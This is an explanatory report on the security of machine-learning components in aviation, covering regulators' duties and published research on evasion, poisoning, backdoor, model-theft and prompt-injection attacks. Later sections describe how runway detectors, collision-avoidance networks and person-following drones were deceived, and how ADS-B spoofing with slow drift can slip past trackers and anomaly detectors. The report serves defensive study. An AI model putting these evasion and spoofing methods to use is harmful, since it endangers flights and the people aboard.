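# Cybersecurity of AI systems in aviation and the duties of operators in India and abroad

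## Where is machine learning used in aviation, and who is responsible for its security?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples. A developer collects data, such as records of past flights or pictures of runways, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples well enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), describes the technique as algorithms "whose performance improves as they are exposed to data". A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system built this way. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the wider term, and EASA's definition also includes programs that reason from a store of written knowledge, as well as older statistical methods. Airlines, airports, air traffic services and aircraft makers now use or test machine-learning components,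 mostly to forecast and to advise. Securing these components means stopping people from misleading, corrupting or copying them.

Engineers develop conventional avionics, the electronics and software aboard an aircraft, by writing down what the aircraft must do, breaking that into requirements for each system and then for each program, and writing code to meet each requirement. An assessor can therefore trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves. This is not possible with a trained model, because its behaviour depends on a great many fitted numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that requirements may never fully describe such behaviour, and that nobody can separate it from the data and the learning process behind it.

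Virk and Virk (2026), in *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a monograph from the United Service Institution of India, add that a trained model cannot be tested exhaustively. That is also true of most ordinary software. The sharper difference is that a trained model lacks the written reason an ordinary avionics program has for each thing it does. EASA's roadmap reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

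The difference matters for security because training data in effect becomes part of the program. Someone who changes the data can change what the component does without changing its code, and a reviewer may miss the change because there is no complete specification to check the component against.

### Uses in the air, in air traffic control and on the ground

This section divides aviation into aircraft, air traffic services, and airline and airport operations. New tools are often announced as "AI" without details of how much they learned from data, so the role of machine learning in the examples below is somewhat uncertain.

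Machine learning has advanced least in aircraft themselves. EASA's 2024 guidance paper included visual guidance and a "virtual co-pilot" among its ideas, according to AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024), and both are still at the research stage. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid that helps crews organise information and compare options, had reached public demonstration by September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

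Air traffic services have gone further in adopting machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a planning tool called SMART, which forecasts congestion so that staff can change schedules and routes hours or days ahead. The FAA began limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*) and had extended it nationwide by 11 November (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*). SMART does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. In Europe, the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL runs a service called COAST, which gives airports models built from their own weather and flight records, according to EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network*. ASTRA, a project to predict and resolve concentrations of heavy traffic along air routes, is still in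 research. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists a real-time validation of such a tool from 2026.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan and follow flights, use an AI decision aid every day. They were sceptical at first, an airline manager recalls in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). According to Virk and Virk, Indian airlines use AI for scheduling and saving fuel, and are testing predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will need attention. Airports in India and elsewhere use face recognition on passengers.

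EASA classifies these systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person who decides. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no real-time human intervention. (Virk and Virk give a scale numbered 1 to 4 that does not match EASA's.) SMART, the Alaska Airlines tool and FOR-DEC AI would all be Level 1. A person can therefore catch a corrupted output before it takes effect, but this protection is limited. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

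### The attacks and where they enter

The vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes largely from computer science. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes technical standards and guidance. Five terms cover most of what concerns aviation. The examples given here are invented for illustration.

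- An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Markings on the ground might lead a camera-based landing aid to misplace the runway.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. False entries in old maintenance records might teach a model that a worn part is sound.
- A backdoor is a hidden fault planted in a model that shows only when a chosen trigger appears. A baggage-screening model might pass every test and still clear any bag that bears a certain pattern.
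- Model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, means working out a model's design or its fitted numbers. An outsider might question an airline's fault predictor until the answers yield a usable copy, and then rehearse evasion attacks on the copy in private.
- Prompt injection works on language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. A line buried in a customer's email might lead an airline's assistant to disclose another passenger's booking.

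Spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver takes for real ones, is older than any of these and also works against systems that don't use machine learning. Aviation is exposed to it because some of its basic signals are open. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022), a survey of conventional aircraft systems, explains that ADS-B, the radio broadcast in which an aircraft reports its identity, position, altitude and speed, is unencrypted. If a trained model takes in ADS-B reports, an attacker can use spoofing to carry out an evasion attack or to poison the records used to train a later model.

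How hard a model is to attack depends a good deal on the stage of its life cycle. The table covers the stages in order, from data collection to updates after deployment. "Operator" means an airline or other aircraft operator, an airport operator or an air traffic service provider.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker must control | Must the attacker enter the operator's network? |
|---|---|---|---|
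| Data | Data poisoning | Some of the records or signals that go into the training set | No, if they come from open broadcasts or outside suppliers; yes, for internal records |
| Training | Data poisoning, backdoor | The training data, the code or the model itself | Only if the operator trains the model; otherwise the target is the supplier |
| Supply | Backdoor | A model, dataset or software library that the operator buys in | No; the operator installs it |
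| Operation | Evasion | What a sensor or data feed picks up | Usually no |
| Operation | Prompt injection | A message, document or web page that the model reads | Usually no |
| Operation | Model theft | The ability to put questions and see the answers | No, for a public service; usually yes, for an internal tool |
| Update | Data poisoning, backdoor | The new training data, or the update on its way to the operator | Depends on who retrains the model and how the update arrives |

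Much of the right-hand column is "no", which is the main way these attacks differ from the usual picture of an intruder breaking into a company's computers. An airline can guard its own network well and still receive a tampered model from a supplier or a misleading image from a camera. Some attacks are harder to carry out, however. To use a backdoor planted through training data, an attacker must control both that data and an input in service, where the trigger has to appear. Vassilev and colleagues find no other class of attack that requires both. They also distinguish "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the model in full, from "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. White-box studies test the worst case, while black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interfaces open to any user.

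SMART illustrates how large an attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could influence a system, can become. By Ryan's account, the tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The FAA's short description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also lists airline schedules, which originate outside the agency. An outside company, Air Space Intelligence, builds the software under a contract that the FAA announced in June in *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026). OPB presents the Alaska Airlines tool as a working example of the same company's technology. In principle, the attack surface therefore includes the sources of those streams and a supplier whose products serve both an airline and the national air traffic system. How much of it an attacker could actually use depends on checks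 that the public descriptions do not cover.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that many AI systems are also open to conventional attacks on the computers that run them, and an intruder who controls the server can replace the model's answer. Aircraft makers limit this risk by separating the networks for flight control, airline information services and passengers. Habler and colleagues caution that the separation is incomplete, because some components that link the aircraft to the ground serve more than one network.

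### Safety and security

In aviation, safety means protection from accidents, and security means protection from deliberate harm. The two developed as separate disciplines that reason differently about failure. A safety engineer estimates how often a part will fail by chance and adds a second one so that both will very rarely fail together. That estimate stops being useful when someone is trying to cause the failure. A false input that causes an error in one copy of a model will cause the same error in an identical copy at the same time, and an attacker can time the attack for bad weather or a busy hour.

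A cyberattack on aviation is a security problem that can also affect safety, so it concerns both disciplines. *Holistic Risk Management in Aviation Cybersecurity*, a presentation by Kumar, the member for operations of the Airports Authority of India, gives the example of tampered maintenance records, which could send an unsafe aircraft into the air. Another example is an attack on the system that controls airport gates, a more traditional security breach that lets the wrong person through. Machine learning makes safety and security even harder to separate, since a wrong output looks much the same whether the error was accidental or someone induced it.

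### Who is responsible

Most governments have split the two subjects between different bodies, so more than one of them may be responsible for dealing with an attack on a machine-learning component. In India, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) is the safety regulator. It certifies aircraft, oversees airworthiness and operational safety, and enforces its own Civil Aviation Requirements, though Virk and Virk find that India has no dedicated route for certifying AI. The Bureau of Civil Aviation Security (BCAS) regulates security at airports and airlines. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency for cyber incidents in every sector, including aviation. Unlike these three bodies, the Airports Authority of India is an operator with duties to meet, because it runs the country's air traffic services and many of its airports.

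In the United States, the FAA regulates safety and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates the security of airports and airlines. The FAA also runs the country's air traffic control, so it is both the safety regulator and the user of SMART. EASA certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts its aviation safety rules, which now cover information security. The European Commission adopts these rules, and national authorities supervise most operators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for states, but it does not certify anything and cannot inspect or fine airlines.

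The texts that these bodies issue differ in legal force, but people in the industry often cite them as if they were equally binding. An ICAO standard binds governments. Kumar reproduces the one on cyber threats, Standard 4.9.1 in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO. Under it, "Each Contracting State shall ensure" that operators protect their critical systems. The recommendation printed after it uses "should" instead of "shall". Neither text binds an airline directly. A state must either write the standard into its own law or regulations or notify ICAO that its practice differs, and an operator's legal duty comes from the national text.

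A binding national rule is one that a regulator can enforce against an operator, for example by imposing a fine or suspending an approval. European Union regulations have the same force in all member states. Guidance describes good practice, but operators don't have to follow it. Vassilev and colleagues state that their terminology is voluntary and lacks the force of law, and EASA's roadmap carries a notice that it is for information only.

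Drafts also cause confusion because they read like rules. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They were still a proposal in September 2026, as the comment period had closed in March but the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA (2026) also released the latest issue of its guidance paper on AI in June as a draft for comment.

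Guidance can still become binding on a particular company. According to EASA's roadmap, the agency already applies its guidance papers to certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements it sets for one product where the general rules have a gap. The manufacturer must meet them to get approval. An airline can also bind a supplier to voluntary guidance by writing it into their contract, but the supplier then owes compliance to the airline, not to a regulator.

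## How can the machine learning on an aircraft be deceived?

The best example is a camera-based landing aid, which works out an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. It depends heavily on a trained model, and researchers have attacked parts of it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), an Airbus study, describes it as a backup for approaches where satellite navigation or the instrument landing system (radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway) has failed or is being jammed. It could also serve small airports without these beams, the case that interested Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*.

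Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that engineers train such an aid on very large numbers of images because no written description could cover every runway in every light and weather. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, cites several research projects as evidence that landing by vision alone is technically feasible.

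### From the camera to the controls

The design that Theau and Ducoffe tested covers the first three of the steps below. A complete landing aid adds the fourth.

1. A camera photographs the view ahead. An attacker outside the aircraft can change what is in view, for instance by laying a pattern on the ground, or can shine light towards the lens. To change the digital image itself, the attacker would need control of the camera or of the aircraft's computers.
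2. A neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple calculations, searches the image for runways. It gives each candidate a confidence score and marks its four corners, and the software keeps the candidate with the highest score. An attacker could lower the real runway's score until the aid finds nothing, create a false runway that scores higher, or shift the corners of the real one.
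3. A geometric calculation finds the position from which the four corners would appear where the network put them. This step has no trained part to deceive, but it relies on stored coordinates for the real corners. If someone has tampered with those, or if the network has misplaced the corners, the answer will be wrong.
4. A controller compares the calculated position with the intended path and steers to remove the difference. It is usually ordinary code and will steer just as readily towards a false position. The attacker needs the error to last long enough to move the aircraft.

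Small errors in the second step can become large ones in the third. Theau and Ducoffe tested this on 1,000 images that had not been attacked. The geometric calculation was typically off by about 70 metres when it used the true corners and by about 200 metres when it used the network's. No one could land an aircraft with errors that large, so attacks on this design target an early prototype.

### Why tiny changes can add up

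The evasion attack, introduced in the previous section, has a simple mathematical form. Let x be an image, stored as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let f be the model and y the correct answer. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training makes it small, and the attacker looks for a change d to the image that makes it large:

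maximise L(f(x + d), y), with ‖d‖ no larger than e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the limit on it, often called the attack budget. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for models that find objects in images. The size can be the largest change to any one pixel, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image.

A simple example shows why the attack works. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. A positive total means "runway". The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image and very hard to see. Pixels with a positive weight become darker and those with a negative weight become brighter, so every change lowers the total. Each change lowers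 it by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2. A total of +1 becomes −1, and the model no longer reports a runway.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. About half of the changes push the total up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is 0.02 instead of 2. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still fail against a deliberate change no stronger than the grain.

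For small changes in input, many real neural networks behave roughly like simple sums. A white-box attacker can use the model to calculate which way to change each pixel's value. A black-box attacker has to work this out by trying inputs and watching the outputs, or by attacking a similar model and hoping the result carries over to the target.

The number of pixels also affects how far an attacker can move the score. With the same weights, an image of only 128 pixels would allow a change of about 0.026. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network that works on runway images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, and suggests that the small input may make the network harder to disrupt with pixel changes. The gain in robustness is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because a model with few inputs tends to give each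 one more weight.

### Experiments on landing and taxiing

Lébé and colleagues trained a standard object detector on about 57,000 runway images from flight simulators, then used white-box attacks that changed the image files directly. They measured performance with a common detection score out of 100, in which a runway counts as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. The detector scored 95.1 on clean images, 16.0 under attacks meant to hide runways, 4.3 under attacks meant to invent them, and 1.6 under attacks on the position of the box.

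The budget in this experiment was extremely small because its total of 1, the same as in the worked example above, covered over three million numbers in each colour image instead of 10,000. Spread evenly, the change to each number would be about 0.0006, which is less than one brightness step, and a camera would round it away. An attack can make larger changes by concentrating them on the runway, but this one required editing the numbers that enter the model, which nobody standing beside a runway can do. The images were also separate stills, so the experiment could not show an effect on a flight path.

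Theau and Ducoffe came closer to real conditions by changing only the aircraft's roll and the picture's contrast, which both vary in normal flight. For each of 100 images, they searched for the worst combination of up to 10 degrees of roll either way and a moderate change in contrast. They counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. Within two seconds of computing per image, the median error had passed 1,000 metres. When the aircraft was less than about 2,600 metres from the runway, allowing roughly 15 degrees of roll was enough to make nine in ten images fail. In some of these cases, the system did not detect the runway at all, which they scored as an error of 5,000 metres.

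A black-box search found these cases. A white-box method did worse than trying values at random because it kept getting stuck on combinations that were bad but not the worst. A model that survives a white-box attack may therefore still be unsafe. An attacker can't choose an airliner's roll angle, but if turbulence and low sun can bring the aid close to failure, an attacker may need to do less to make it fail.

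Neither experiment used the false positions to steer an aircraft. Shoouri and colleagues built a complete chain for that purpose, in which a simulated Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, flew using a camera and a controller. A search program looked for conditions that would make the aircraft violate the landing requirements.

Boeing's TaxiNet does a similar job on the ground. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and hand-written code turns that estimate into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A Berkeley team tested the system in a flight simulator for the 2020 study *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, without being told which images Boeing had used for training. They added a tyre mark to the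 simulated runway and varied its position and appearance, but dropped it from the tests because its effect was negligible. This is reassuring about ordinary dirt but weaker evidence about attacks, because the team did not tailor the mark to the network's weaknesses.

### Printed patches

An attacker who can't edit the image can still place a physical patch, a printed pattern designed to deceive the model, in front of the camera. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the scene. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes an early digital version that replaced a block of pixels in the corner of a picture, which nobody could do in the real world, and later work that used a printed pattern, held in front of a person, to hide that person from a detector.

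In a digital attack, the attacker can calculate a new change for every frame, but a physical patch is fixed before the aircraft arrives and has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern that gives the largest average loss over all these conditions. This pattern is usually weaker in each condition than one designed for that condition alone.

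A study of self-driving cars gives an idea of how much weaker a single patch is than changes made separately to each frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that the patch caused collisions in 13.6% of simulated drives, compared with 38.4% for the frame-by-frame changes. A patch with a random texture, tested on one recorded drive, did not change collision rates. The effect came from fitting the pattern to the model, so the harmless tyre mark is little evidence that a fitted pattern would also be harmless.

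The task is harder still when the camera is in the air. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the camera is farther away, the apparent size of the patch changes a great deal, and the angle, light and weather vary. Different cameras also process the same scene differently. Printed patches can still have an effect. In an experiment reported in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), researchers put them on or around cars viewed from above, and the detector's confidence that an object was there fell by between 25% and 85%.

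Simulated tests of patches need some caution. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, researchers usually paste the patch onto the finished picture instead of placing it in the simulated scene. The scene's shadows and lighting then don't affect the patch, and it may stop working once the simulator renders it as part of the scene.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance and direction of another aircraft, called the intruder, along with the headings and speeds of both. It chooses one of five pieces of advice: no action, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

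The original design looks up the answer in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), these take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, so researchers proposed replacing them with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 megabytes. The networks have become a favourite test case for computer scientists, but aircraft do not carry them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses the related networks HCAS and VCAS in its tests and describes them as open-source proofs of concept based on early prototypes.

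Each network has only five inputs, so an attacker cannot combine thousands of tiny changes as in an image. The attacker instead looks for places where a slightly different distance or angle changes the advice. *ReLUSyn* (2021) defines this problem for ACAS Xu and HCAS, assuming an attacker who wants the two aircraft to collide. In the simplest version, the attacker picks one wrong piece of advice and looks for false sensor readings that make the network give it. In harder versions, the attacker also chooses the order in which the network must rank the alternatives.

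To carry this out, an attacker would have to falsify the sensor data, for instance by spoofing ADS-B. The tables are also exposed to false data. Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) that the whole ACAS X family acts on sensor data it cannot verify.

Researchers disagree about how much the networks' own errors matter. *DeepSafe* (2017) examined one of the 45 networks and found cases in which a small change in the input produced the wrong advice. Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed the cases but called them borderline and not very important. They were judging single pieces of advice, but an aircraft follows a long series of them.

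*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) followed the whole series. In one of its simulated encounters, the aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path when the networks advised a right turn. The turn eventually took it back into the path and caused a near mid-air collision, although no one had tampered with the inputs. The encounter was extreme, with the intruder flying at about 650 knots and the aircraft at under 70, but it shows that errors at the border can lead to a collision course, and that an attacker might only need to bring about a situation that the networks already handle badly.

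### Drones and air taxis

The strongest physical evidence comes from small drones. Many can follow a person automatically. A neural network draws a box around the person in the camera image, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that made the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead. A smaller box normally means the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

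An object's size in the image is proportional to its real size divided by its distance. If the pattern halves the height of the box, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the original height, so a drone following from 12 metres would come in to about 6. This ignores the difference in size between the umbrella and the person. Some of the patterns contained smaller and smaller details, so the box kept shrinking as the drone approached.

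The team tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without access to their software. They brought the DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, in 60% of flights, and to within 6 metres in 30%, but it never crashed. Of the two lighter drones, which follow from only about 2 metres, the DJI Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has tracking checks that the others lack.

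Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. It was a roughly human-shaped pattern that the team had fitted to a different, publicly available tracking network. The study also reports white-box trials in which two of the patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time. Those trials are weaker evidence than the flights because a person on the ground carried the drone forward as the tracking software would have moved it.

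*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a patch on a second drone, so that an attacker could place it anywhere in the victim drone's view, and tested the idea on a public model and dataset. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) then reported a flight in which one small drone used its patches to lure another away from the person it was supposed to follow.

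Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over short distances. Their makers plan to use cameras to find landing pads and avoid obstacles, including in city streets where tall buildings disturb satellite signals. Glass, signs and bright lights can confuse these cameras even without an attack.

Most of the evidence on deliberate attacks comes from other fields. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite Patch-Noobj, a patch attack that hides aircraft from detectors and cuts the detectors' precision by up to 48%, as a realistic threat to air taxis. The figure appears to come from remote-sensing images taken from far above the aircraft, so it may not hold for an air taxi detecting traffic ahead of it.

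### From a deceived model to an endangered aircraft

A wrong output does not necessarily cause an accident. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that, in cars, only some patches cause a wrong prediction that then leads to unsafe driving. For an aircraft on approach, several things can stop a wrong output from causing an accident.

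Distance is probably the biggest obstacle. The umbrellas worked well at up to about 20 metres, which an airliner landing at 70 metres per second covers in less than a third of a second. A pattern one metre wide at 20 metres would have to be 100 metres wide to look the same to the same camera from 2 kilometres away. If it lay flat on the ground, it would also appear only about one-twentieth of its real length, because airliners usually descend at about 3 degrees. A sharper camera would help the attacker, but the pattern would still be very large and hard to hide, and it would have to lie at an airport or under the approach path.

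The view also changes throughout the approach as the runway grows in the image, the light shifts and the aircraft rolls and pitches. A pattern that works in only a few frames may cause a brief error that the controller smooths out. To move the aircraft off its path, the error has to stay roughly the same for many seconds. The experiments on runway images provide little evidence about whether a pattern can do this, since Theau and Ducoffe leave the consistency of errors across video frames to later work.

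The kind of error matters as much as its size. If the runway disappears from the display, the crew knows something is wrong and can break off the landing, which is disruptive but seldom dangerous. A believable position that is wrong by a few dozen metres is worse because nothing alerts the crew to it. It is also harder to produce, since the attacker has to move all four corners so that they still look like a runway.

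Other sensors can expose such an error. An aircraft can compare the position estimated from its camera with satellite navigation, radio beams or its height above the ground, and an air taxi can compare it with laser measurements of its surroundings. This protection is limited because the camera is meant as a backup for when the other signals are missing, so an attacker who jams satellite navigation first may also remove the comparison. Ghazanfari and colleagues also cite work in which an attack deceived a camera and a laser sensor together.

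The pilot provides another safeguard. *LARD* (2023) notes that in good visibility a pilot must still see the runway at a set distance in the final phase of a landing. A pattern on the ground would look largest to the camera in this same phase, so the attack would be strongest when the crew could most easily see that the aid was wrong. The safeguard depends on the crew looking out of the window and trusting what they see over the system's output, so EASA's warning about excessive trust in automation applies here.

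Future aircraft, however, may have no pilot to look out of the window. *LARD* is partly a response to plans for airliners with one pilot, who may not be able to do everything that a landing requires. Some air taxi makers intend to carry no pilot and have someone on the ground supervise the flight. That person would depend on the aircraft's sensors and on a radio link, which Ghazanfari and colleagues consider vulnerable to jamming. The drones that followed the umbrellas were in much the same position, because a camera controlled them and nothing on board reliably overruled it. They were also slow, cheap and close to the attacker. An air taxi landing on a rooftop pad would also be slow and close, so the drone experiments are probably a better guide to its risks than to those of an airliner.

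## How can false data mislead machine learning in air traffic control?

Controllers who direct aircraft between airports cannot see the aircraft, so they work from a screen on which software combines radar data with the positions that aircraft report by radio. Machine-learning components use the same data. An attacker who can transmit a convincing false position can therefore reach the model without a printed pattern or a nearby camera.

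### What the signals carry

Most aircraft find their position with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position. The receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite, and with four or more satellites it can calculate its own position and correct its clock. The format of the civil signals is public, and most civil receivers cannot check that a signal came from a satellite. The genuine signals are also very faint when they arrive, so a transmitter that imitates them at higher power can make the receiver calculate a false position.

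ADS-B passes that position on to controllers and other aircraft. Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* that each message has 112 bits on the frequency most airliners use. The aircraft's address takes up 24 bits, the report itself 56, and a check number 24. An aircraft sends position and speed messages about every half second. The receiver uses the check number to detect whether interference has damaged the message, but the number doesn't prove who sent the message, because anyone can calculate the right one for a false message.

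A digital signature would prove who sent a message, but it is hard to add. One common kind is 512 bits long, more than four times the length of the message itself, so aircraft would have to send extra messages on a frequency they all share. Authorities would also have to distribute keys to aircraft around the world, which Ying and colleagues regard as an open problem.

A false position can enter the system in two ways. In GNSS spoofing, the attacker deceives the aircraft's receiver, and the aircraft then broadcasts the wrong position through a genuine transmitter. *Security of ADS-B and Remote ID Systems* (Shi, Caleb and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an indirect way of altering ADS-B. In ADS-B spoofing, the attacker transmits the false messages directly. The attacker can report a "ghost" aircraft that does not exist, replay an earlier recording, or change the reported path of a real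 flight. An aircraft can also broadcast under another aircraft's address.

Primary radar detects aircraft by their echoes and needs no equipment on board, so it can expose a ghost aircraft, which returns no echo. It cannot expose a false address used by a real aircraft, because that aircraft still appears on the radar. Checks on the radio signal may detect an attacker's transmitter, but they will not detect a spoofed GNSS position broadcast by a genuine transmitter.

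### From the radio to the forecast

After a receiver decodes a message, a program called a tracker combines it with earlier reports and any radar data to maintain one track for each aircraft. The tracker predicts each aircraft's next position and rejects or discounts a report that is too far from it.

A tracker that compares each reported position with its prediction will usually reject a sudden jump, but may accept a slow drift. Suppose it accepts reports within 300 metres of its prediction, and an attacker adds another 10 metres to the error with each message. At two messages a second, the aircraft appears to fly slightly faster than it really is, and after a little over four minutes the track is 5 kilometres out. Radar would reveal the error where it has coverage, but over oceans and in remote areas ADS-B may be the only surveillance available.

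Other tools then use the track. A trajectory predictor forecasts an aircraft's path from its positions, speeds and altitudes over the last few minutes. *Phased Flight Trajectory Prediction with Deep Learning* (2022) presents a deep-learning predictor and describes such forecasting as mainstream research in air traffic management. An arrival sequencer uses forecasts to set the landing order, and a conflict detector compares them to find aircraft that may come too close to each other.

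False data about an aircraft's position or heading can cause errors in a model's forecasts, and these errors can grow over time. An aircraft approaching at 125 metres per second takes 40 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so a position error of that size could make its predicted arrival 40 seconds too early or too late. This matters when aircraft land a minute or two apart. At cruising speed, a heading error of 4 degrees shifts the forecast position by nearly 10 kilometres after ten minutes. Controllers commonly keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart en route, so the model could predict a false conflict or miss a real one.

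### What machine learning adds

None of those examples depends on machine learning. A conflict detector programmed entirely by hand would also warn about a ghost aircraft, because it would be calculating correctly from false input.

The second kind of false data exploits how a particular model responds. A simple predictor extends the current path in a straight line, so a small error in heading causes a proportionate error in the forecast. A learned predictor may have learned that a slight change in heading at a certain point usually comes before a turn. If an attacker imitates that change, the model could forecast the whole turn from that change alone. This is an evasion attack like those on runway images, but the altered input has to look like a path an aircraft could fly.

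Most experiments on trajectory predictors involve road traffic. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) made small changes to the recorded movements of cars and raised the prediction error by about 150%. Smoothing the tracks and training on altered ones reduced the error under attack by 28%. *DTP-Attack* (2026) raised errors to between 1.9 and 4.2 times their normal level without access to the model's internals. These figures may not apply to airliners, which turn more slowly than cars and usually follow a filed flight plan that software can compare with the forecast.

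There is more direct evidence on models that choose manoeuvres. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that had learned by trial and reward to keep simulated aircraft apart, comparing false inputs at every step with false inputs at chosen moments only. The selective attack caused as many extra collisions while altering the inputs about a quarter as often. An attacker who understands the model can therefore do the same harm with less false data, which gives a detector less to find.

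*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes earlier work that used a model's own estimates of how well each situation would turn out to calculate the most damaging false readings. Training against bad data can help. In simulations, a model in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) kept small drones apart better than a baseline model when GPS was degraded or spoofed.

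For now, simple fakes such as ghost aircraft are probably a more serious threat than false data designed to mislead a model. Someone who can insert a ghost aircraft can already cause confusion without studying any model, and designing false data for a model is worth the effort mainly when simpler fakes no longer get through.

### Learned detectors of false tracks

Machine learning can also help find false data. Kumar lists anomaly detection among the emerging trends in aviation cybersecurity, and researchers have built many detectors for ADS-B. Much of the researchers' data comes from the OpenSky Network, a group of volunteer-run receivers that records air traffic for research.

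The usual detector trains only on genuine flights. It learns either to predict the next report or to compress a series of reports and rebuild it. Because it has seen only normal traffic, it should do this badly when a track is false. The size of the error is the score:

s = ‖x − x̂‖, with an alarm if s is greater than R

Here x is the received report, x̂ is the model's version of it, and R is the threshold. One method sets R at the average score for normal traffic plus three standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine flights that have turned to avoid weather or abandoned a landing.

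*Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) introduced the approach to ADS-B and reports that its detector found every injected attack, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Gradual drifts were harder for later detectors of this type to detect.

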